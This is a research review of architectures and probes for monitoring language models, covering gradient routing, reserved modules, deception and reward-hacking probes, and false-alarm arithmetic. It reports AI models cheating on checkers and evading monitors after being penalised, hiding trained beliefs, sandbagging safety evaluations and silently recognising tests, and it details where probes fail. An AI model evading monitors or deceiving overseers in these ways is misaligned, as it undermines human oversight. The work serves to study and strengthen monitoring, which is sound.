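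The false alarms could be a serious problem in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the test. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

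RouteScan offers only partial privacy. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct artificial medical prompts from the counts, they recovered none of the exact names, dates or other sensitive details, but they could often infer broader facts, such as whether a prompt concerned cancer. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which detailed routing records revealed information about users' queries.

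The tests covered harmful requests, which appear in the prompt. RouteScan measures routing only while the model reads the prompt, but a model may not begin to deceive the user until partway through its answer. Wang and colleagues found that routing while the model reads the prompt does not reliably predict routing during the answer.

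## Modules reserved for dangerous capabilities

Lv and colleagues had to train RouteScan's detector on examples of harmful requests because nobody had decided in advance what each expert would learn. A developer could instead decide before training that only one part of the network will learn virology. If the separation holds, a monitor can detect when the model is using its knowledge of virology from activity in that part, and the developer can remove that knowledge by deleting the part. Researchers have achieved much of this separation for several subjects, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. However, they have tested it only by deleting the reserved part and have not monitored the part's activity while the model runs.

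### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method behind most of this work. The developer reserves some units, often by adding them to an ordinary network, and labels the training text on the chosen subject. The whole network predicts each labelled text as usual. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error, but it applies the change only to the reserved weights. In the simplest version, a weight w changes by

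−η · m · ∂L/∂w

where L is the prediction error, η is the step size and m is a mask. For labelled text, m is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. For other text, m is usually 1 everywhere. The method leaves the training goal alone and controls only where the network stores what it learns.

Suppose a network has a general module and a virology module, which contribute a and b to its skill at predicting virology text. Both start at 0, and the error disappears when a + b = 1. Ordinary training changes both equally, so each stops at 0.5. Deleting the virology module would then leave half the skill. With gradient routing, training on virology text changes only b, which rises to 1 while a stays at 0.

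Missed labels do less harm than one might expect, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose labelled texts have already raised b to 0.8 when some unlabelled virology texts update both modules. The modules split the remaining 0.2 equally, so a rises only to 0.1. If the developer had instead filtered the labelled texts out of the training data, the unlabelled ones could have raised a to 1.

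Researchers trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits to a code of 32 numbers. Training on images of 0–4 updated only the first half of this code, and training on 5–9 only the second half. A separate decoder, trained to rebuild images from the second half alone, could reproduce 5–9 but gave nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. The second half therefore held almost no information about 0–4.

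A reserved part can also absorb related concepts it wasn't meant to hold. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to align with that entry. A module reserved for dangerous virology might similarly respond to ordinary medicine.

The largest test by Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology papers and 1.94 on general web text. They then repaired the model with a little training on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. The loss remained 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology papers but only 0.03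 higher on web text, so the deletion had removed some virology knowledge. But the model had clearly been using the reserved units for all kinds of text, so a monitor could have learned little from their activity.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method stopped gradients at the outputs of certain layers, which also disturbed the training of earlier layers and let some weights outside the reserved part learn from labelled text. The new version blocks updates to individual weights throughout the network. It also switches off the reserved weights for some of the general text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

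Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models. With filtering, leakage by this measure is always 100%, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

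They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward units in each layer for biology. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, so some biology surely remained in articles with other labels. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Models trained without the biology articles performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 4–5%.

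The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to the ordinary level took 350 steps of further training, the same number as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure recovered in 50 steps.

Removal weakened other subjects too. The loss was equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 5% less compute on general knowledge (*Beyond Data Filtering* also gives this figure as 6%), and 38% less on medicine, chemistry and the environment. On these neighbouring subjects, filtering out only the biology articles was equivalent to 7% less compute, while filtering out the neighbouring subjects as well was equivalent to 67% less. Both filtered models were better than the ordinary model at general knowledge, because the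 saved compute was used to train them on more general text.

### GRAM: several subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each feedforward layer, beside a large general module. If E₁ is the general module and E₂, E₃ and so on are the subject modules, the layer's output is

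E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. Text on a subject always updates its module. It also updates the general weights some of the time, in half the batches in the main tests, because freezing them completely would reduce performance. During some of the general text, a randomly chosen module is active too, so that general skills don't depend on which modules are on.

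The table shows results for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with a separate module for each of four story topics. Each score compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.77 means the ordinary model predicted that kind of text equally well after 77% of its training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
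|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model performed almost as well as five separate filtered models. But the filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. Monitoring the alien module would therefore detect only the extra knowledge that the module adds.

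The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. The removal also withstood retraining on half a million tokens, though an attacker with more data would probably recover some of the skill. The four modules worked well together, so one training run gave 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

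In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its general score was also slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

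All these scores measure next-token prediction, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic collaborated on the research but says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

GRAM was designed for removing modules, and it lacks a router, which would be useful for monitoring. The operator switches a module on for a whole deployment, and the module then processes every token, even in text about an unrelated subject such as cooking. A monitor would therefore have to measure how much the module contributes to each token. That might work, because deleting a module mainly harmed predictions of a small set of subject-specific tokens. Cloud and colleagues suggested in 2024 that strong activity in a reserved module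 could reveal the use of a capability, but neither they nor Roland and colleagues tested this.

### Routing as an alarm

In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose an architecture built for monitoring. They worry that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much of its reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor needs a signal outside the model's control. They report no experiments.

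In this design, text first passes through a shared module called the commander, a mixture-of-experts transformer in which some experts have assigned skills, such as long-term planning, deception or evading detection. A router then sends each token to one or more larger modules, each several layers deep. Most tokens go to a generalist module without dangerous knowledge, while specialist modules handle subjects such as virology and cyberattacks. A final shared module, the interpreter, processes the results and produces the output.

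During training, labels on the data determine which experts and modules the routers use, and gradient routing or freezing stops other parts of the network from learning the same skills. Watts and Sokol would also exempt the experts reserved for dangerous capabilities from load balancing, which would otherwise send them unrelated tokens.

The monitor records which labelled parts process each token. If the pattern looks dangerous, the operator could switch off a module, require permission for the model's next action or pass the task to a weaker model. Watts and Sokol expect the most useful warning to be unusual activity in experts for strategy or deception during a task that also activates a module for a dangerous subject.

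Requiring both signals could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that among 100,000 harmless requests, 1,000 use the virology module and 5,000 make heavy use of the strategy experts. If the two are unrelated, only about 50 requests would do both and set off a false alarm. But harmless virology requests can also involve planning, such as when scientists design experiments or health officials prepare vaccination campaigns. If 30% of them do, there would be 300 false alarms. The combined alarm would also miss someone who asks for a dangerous fact without asking the model for help with strategy.

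Watts and Sokol plan five tests on small models:

- whether module activity reveals the use of a capability better than the model's output does, when the model writes no reasoning
- whether deleting a specialist module removes its skill and spares others
- how much performance the design loses against a standard mixture of experts, with a gap below 10% as the hope
- whether a skill moves elsewhere when training penalises the model for using the labelled expert
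- whether developers can convert an existing model cheaply

GRAM's results are encouraging for the second test, but none of the gradient-routing studies has tried the first, on which the proposal depends.

### Objections and replies

If a dangerous capability leaked into shared weights, the model could use it without activating the module reserved for it, and the monitor would miss it. Watts and Sokol reply that selective gradient masking and GRAM have confined knowledge in small models, and that training could penalise other parts of the network for performing well on a dangerous subject. They add that even if some knowledge leaks, a model will probably still use the specialist module, because doing so gives better results.

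That last point is plausible for difficult tasks, but the earlier results transfer only partly to their design. The commander and interpreter process every token, so they have many chances to learn a dangerous subject. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, describes another difficulty, which comes from the router. If the router leaves the virology module off while the model trains on unlabelled virology text, the module cannot absorb that text. In the two-module example, b would then contribute nothing and a could rise to 1.

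Cloud and colleagues successfully trained a gate, but only in a very small game-playing network. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid towards either a diamond or a ghost, and the network had one expert for each goal. Labels on a small share of games were enough to separate the experts, and the researchers could then steer the agent to the diamond by using only the diamond expert.

A model might also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous capability. Watts and Sokol answer that it would be hard for a model to become good at designing chemical weapons without ever activating the relevant module, and much easier for it to use the module. Their answer assumes that the router recognises the subject even when the model approaches it in an unfamiliar way. If the model taught itself virology from the internet, they expect that monitoring its searches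 and other actions would reveal this. A user could also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, could gradually move a capability out of its module. Watts and Sokol propose that developers keep labelling tasks during this stage and freeze or restrict the modules that a task shouldn't change. They also warn developers never to penalise a model because the monitor raised an alarm, since the model could learn to avoid the alarm instead of the behaviour.

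*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both the warning and the remedy. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by changing the code that checked its answers. Their monitor caught the crudest kind of cheating and always missed the others. When they penalised the cheating it caught, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so on about 26% of attempts.

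In their alternative, called GRAFT, the model still received a reward for cheating, but attempts that the monitor flagged updated only a removable set of added units. With these units in place, the model used the crude method on up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted them, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. A separation can therefore survive reinforcement learning, at least when the original model's weights stay frozen, as they did here. In some of the smaller experiments, however, the model learned less of the intended task than it did with a penalty, perhaps because the deleted units also held useful skills.

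The most practical objection is that developers would have to build the design in from the start of training. Watts and Sokol agree that this is a significant drawback. They suggest that a developer might copy parts of an existing model, train the copies as specialists and join them together, but they expect weaker separation, and the developer would need to remove what the original model had already learned. *Selective modularity* explains that gradient routing needs labels at the time the network learns a concept. GRAFT worked on models that were already trained, but the habit it confined was mostly new, whereas a finished model trained on virology already stores that knowledge throughout its weights.

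Watts and Sokol also expect the loss of capability to be tolerable, and cite 6% for selective gradient masking. That figure covers only general knowledge, measured after the module is deleted. A monitored model keeps its modules, and in the standard version of selective gradient masking, the model trained on Wikipedia, with its module still in place, knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version reduced this penalty to 30%, with almost no loss in other subjects, but deleting its module removed less of the biology. GRAM performed close to an ordinary model on its reserved subjects, so it is a better guide to how much capability monitoring might sacrifice, although it did not include the learned routing that Watts and Sokol need.

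### Virology and deception

Virology suits these methods because people can recognise it in a text. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic labels, and Roland and colleagues took papers from a biomedical archive. But deception can use knowledge from any subject. A true statement about a vaccine and a lie about it may differ by one word, so labelling by subject would send both to the virology module. A module trained on spy novels and reports of fraud trials could, like Steerling's alignment concepts, miss an actual lie. As Watts and Sokol acknowledge, it might also activate for innocent reasons, such as the model checking whether a web page is true.

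The strategic half of their combined alarm therefore depends on the skills that are hardest to label. *Selective modularity* says honesty is too abstract to tie to particular tokens. It suggests that a classifier, a linear probe or another language model could supply the labels, but warns that the labelled text would also contain much that the whole model should learn.

GRAFT shows that labels can mark a behaviour that isn't tied to a particular subject. In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating. After they deleted the reserved units, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of them with the same prompt. This was a single training run, and without the prompt the method had no clear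 advantage. Still, the result suggests that a module can capture a general tendency when only a fraction of the cases are labelled.

Cheating on a coding task, however, leaves evidence in the code. To label a lie, someone has to know both what is true and whether the model internally represented it correctly, since an honest mistake can look the same. If a linear probe could reliably supply that label, a developer could use the probe as the monitor and keep the ordinary architecture.

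## Ordinary transformers read by probes, and the detection of deception

A developer who reads a finished model with probes gives up no capability, because they can choose whichever architecture performs best and decide what to monitor after training. Probes also add almost nothing to running costs. If a new concern comes up after release, the developer can train another probe without changing the model, whereas a reserved module generally has to exist before the model learns the subject.

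Researchers have also tested probes on models much larger than most of the readable designs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is evidence against the worry that models become harder to read as they improve. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

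If probes can detect deception reliably, there is little reason to adopt a special architecture. So far, probes detect some lies very well but often fail on kinds of lies that differ from their training examples.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known test is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They instructed a language model to be honest or dishonest, and gave it the same true scientific statements after each instruction. They recorded activations from the tokens before the last five in each statement, where the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. To judge a new answer, they averaged the probe's score over the answer's tokens.

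The test scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive. In one, it had to report to its manager after trading on inside information. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe scored a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the scenario. However, Carmichael (2026) points out in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that the probe sometimes responded to text about deception when the model was not deceiving anyone.

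Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by the average of its token scores. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. The correction does not affect the ranking results, which do not depend on a threshold.

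### Lies that come from training

In their own tests, Cooney and colleagues first used trivia questions. They paired each question with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that encouraged lying, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the 31 models, each detector's balanced accuracy tended to be higher for models that scored higher on a general capability index, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

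A model that lies because it was prompted to is a poor substitute for one that learned in training to hide something. Researchers have trained models to lie, but it is often unclear whether those models believe the opposite of what they write. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have only learned to produce the word "green", and in either case there is no lie to detect.

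Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One treats every user as female. When asked to translate a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms such as "allée", but if the user asks about their own gender, it replies that it has no information. To check that the models had learned more than memorised replies, the researchers tested them on tasks unlike those in training. The models assumed the gender they had been trained to assume in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other.

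The table compares prompted lies with these trained ones. The ranking score is the chance that the detector gives a random lie a higher suspicion score than a random honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | Ranking score, prompted | Ranking score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
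| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its ranking score stayed well above 0.5. Its scores still carried some information about deception, and part of the failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the data. An operator would need examples of the new kind of lie to adjust the threshold, and would not have them.

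The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an unmodified model to keep the secret about gender, the first probe already performed near chance, so it did not cover this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that the extra training made the lie harder for that probe to detect. Detection might be even worse in a model trained against a monitor, because such training can teach a model not to trigger the monitor.

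A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select them.

Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can help auditors alongside other tools, which needs only a moderate signal. They think detectors are far from being able to justify confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

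### What the probes had learned

One explanation for poor transfer is that a probe learns something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight earlier probes. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which produced 8,916 answers.

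Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false answer obeys it. In one example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but in the wrong format, while "[11]" is wrong but in the requested format. The table shows scores for how well the probe ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answer as more truthful.

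| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
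| The same kind of statements, plus orders to answer falsely (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first four probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of truth. For the probe in the last row, von Klinski and colleagues removed that shortcut by adding questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. They trained the probe on both the right and the wrong reply, labelling each as true or false. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data targeted that confusion. The persona scores are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas.

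Other confusions probably remain. In the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 with a shared persona prompt. The researchers could not fully explain the low score.

The persona tests also define lying broadly, as saying anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. A model playing a flat-earther at a user's request isn't deceiving that user, so a probe that doesn't flag its answers hasn't necessarily missed a deception. The reversed scores on the arithmetic test are harder to explain this way, because "[11]" is wrong under any definition.

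The last two rows of the table matter most for the choice of architecture. The model was the same in both, and the large improvement came from training the probe on better examples. Some failures that seem to show that a network is unreadable may therefore come from poor labelling. A readable architecture would not remove this problem, because someone training a named concept or a reserved module for deception could choose examples with the same flaw.

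### Probes in Gemini

Google already uses probes to monitor versions of Gemini open to the public. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed these monitors, including probes developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The standard linear probe scores a text by averaging over its tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

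where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w is the probe's list of weights and n is the number of tokens. In a long prompt, this average can bury a short harmful request. Suppose ten tokens of a 1,000-token prompt score +5 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe with a threshold of zero passes the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that is a small nonlinear network. It computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In this example it would find the +5. Taking the highest value risks false alarms on long texts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score highly. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

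The table shows error rates on several kinds of prompts, including a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts as a separate monitor.

| Error (%) | Probe averaging all tokens | Probe using ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
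| Attacks disguised in a narrative missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The windowed probe was roughly as accurate overall as the language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was trained only on short prompts, and training another probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. Cascades, which use the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones, gave the best results. One cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these comparisons are highly uncertain.

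This is good evidence that a developer can monitor a leading model without redesigning it. It is weaker evidence about deception, because experts could label the attacks by reading them and the probes examined only what users wrote, not the model's answers. The misses on disguised attacks also show that unfamiliar inputs remain a problem for both the probe and the language model.

Cheating by the model itself is a closer comparison. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit a flaw in a task to get a reward they haven't earned, and describes probes that need little enough computation to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Cheating is also easier to label than lying, as with GRAFT's coding tasks.

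### Detection without labels

When someone can already label a concept, a probe has an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels. Because an autoencoder learns to reproduce activations as a whole, it may neglect a direction in which they vary little. If a concept accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a layer's activations, an autoencoder that drops it loses only that 0.1%, but a probe trained on the concept can concentrate on it. In GPT-2, the direction that Carmichael found most useful for predicting errors was nearly perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, and sparse autoencoders partly obscured it.

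Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when it published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In its test on detecting harmful requests, a plain linear probe worked better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts than a probe built on sparse features. That test also concerned users' requests rather than lies by the model, so it is less certain how the two probes compare at detecting deception.

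Features and single neurons may be more useful before anyone knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given further training. An auditor could use such tools to find a suspicious concept, then collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it.

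*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another method, which turns activations directly into sentences. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Descriptions tend to become more informative as training continues, because omitting what the activations contain makes the vector harder to rebuild.

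Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods, because the training does not directly reward true descriptions. The method also needs a full language model to describe the activations, so it takes far more compute than a probe.

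Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic's investigations of recent misconduct by AI systems, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions, often depend on finding out what the model was representing when it acted.

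### Rare lies and false alarms

As with RouteScan's harmful requests, most alarms will be false if deception is rare. If a fraction p of answers is deceptive, and the monitor catches a fraction r of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and the monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million answers, it catches 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 0.9% of its alarms are correct, so a person checking them would read about 112 flagged answers for each deceptive one. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one honest answer in 11,000.

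Better recall barely helps, because even if a monitor caught every deceptive answer, only 1% of its alarms would be correct at the same 1% false-alarm rate. This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they chose their thresholds.

A second check can do much more. If a slower monitor with the same error rates examines every alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, 81 real deceptions and about 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap, as with Watts and Sokol's combined alarm. For example, a story about a swindler might mislead both monitors.

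Auditors can also look for patterns instead of judging single answers. Suppose a model lies in one answer in ten when users ask about its own goals. The monitor would flag 9.9% of its answers on that subject, compared with about 1% elsewhere. A few hundred answers would be enough to reveal the difference, though not to establish which flagged answers were lies. Probes with moderate accuracy could therefore fulfill the weaker of the two hopes that Cooney and colleagues describe.

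The same arithmetic applies to a monitor built into the architecture. To improve much on a probe, a labelled unit or module would have to produce far fewer false alarms on honest answers, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for deception detection with any of the readable designs.

### How ordinary design choices affect a probe

The case for reading models after training assumes that the information is still there to read. Carmichael, an independent researcher, argues that whether it is depends on the architecture and the training, even among ordinary transformers. Carmichael bases this argument on a probe that predicts the model's mistakes in guessing the next token.

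A model's own confidence already predicts many of those mistakes, and anyone can observe it without a probe. Carmichael therefore measures what the probe adds. The measure is a partial correlation, which compares two rankings after removing what a third quantity explains. If a is the probe's score, b is the error and c is the model's confidence, then

partial correlation = (r_ab − r_ac·r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²))

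where each r is an ordinary correlation between rankings. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the error, and both have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, so more than half of the apparent signal was confidence in another form. Carmichael's version controls for the length of the activation vector as well. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29, and across 14 models these controls removed 60% of it on average.

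The main experiment used Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes trained on the same text with nearly the same procedure. The table shows the partial correlation at the best layer of each model.

| Parameters | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
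| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 0.24 |

The two models with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, while the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Another version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, also scored 0.10. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better on the low-scoring models, and no layer in those models came close to the range of the other six.

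Early in training, the signal was present in both the 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameter models, which each scored about 0.3. Both scores then dropped, and only the smaller model's recovered for good. The larger model kept getting better at predicting text throughout and finished ahead of the smaller one, so a developer who tracked only performance would have noticed nothing wrong.

The evidence that the number of layers and heads caused the loss is suggestive but thin. The number of layers and the number of heads vary together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Among the eight models in the table, only two pairs have the same number of layers and heads. Two models that scored poorly for unrelated reasons would still have had a 2 in 28 chance, or about 7%, of being one of those pairs. The repeated result without duplicates makes an accident less likely, but it used the same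 architecture and much of the same text.

Training evidently matters too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, yet Mistral scored 0.31 and Llama 0.09. An engineer therefore cannot know in advance what number of layers is safe, and would have to measure each combination of architecture and training.

The result also concerns prediction errors, which are very different from deception. On fluent falsehoods from a set of trick questions, Carmichael's probe performed at or near chance in all three models tested. Even for ordinary errors, its practical value was modest. When the probe and a confidence monitor could each flag a fifth of GPT-2's tokens, 14.9% of all errors were caught only by the probe, compared with the 13.0% expected from random flagging in place of the probe.

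A model can lose one readable signal and keep others, so a low score doesn't mean that it is unreadable in general. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09, but Bhalla and colleagues found clear curves for dates, ages and temperatures in the same model. Carmichael's findings therefore don't predict in which models deception would be hard to detect. Carmichael lists deception among the targets researchers could test next.

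If the pattern does extend to deception, developers have less reason to ignore readability until training is over. They would not need an unusual architecture, however. They could train probes on early versions of several ordinary designs with similar performance and prefer the one that stayed readable. Carmichael suggests that developers could also adjust training to preserve a chosen signal, but did not try this.

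### Comparing architectures on deception

Nobody appears to have compared how well probes detect deception in models with different architectures but equal capability. Cooney and colleagues ranked their 31 models by capability, but the models also differed in training data, size and design. Carmichael compared architectures but did not measure deception. The studies of readable designs measured labels, circuits or the removal of skills, not deception.

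Cooney and colleagues' results allow one rough comparison, between Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, and Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family with a similar total size. On prompted lies, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 in the mixture of experts and 0.76 in the dense model. When the researchers asked instead whether the answer was honest or truthful, the two models had identical scores, 0.75 for one wording and 0.74 for the other. These figures give no consistent sign that expert routing makes lies easier to detect.

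A proper test would train several architectures on the same text and adjust their sizes until they performed equally well. Researchers would then give each model the same hidden belief, train probes on the same examples, and compare how many lies the probes detected at the same rate of false alarms. The second half of this experiment is feasible, since Cooney and colleagues needed only about 2,000 written questions to instil each belief.

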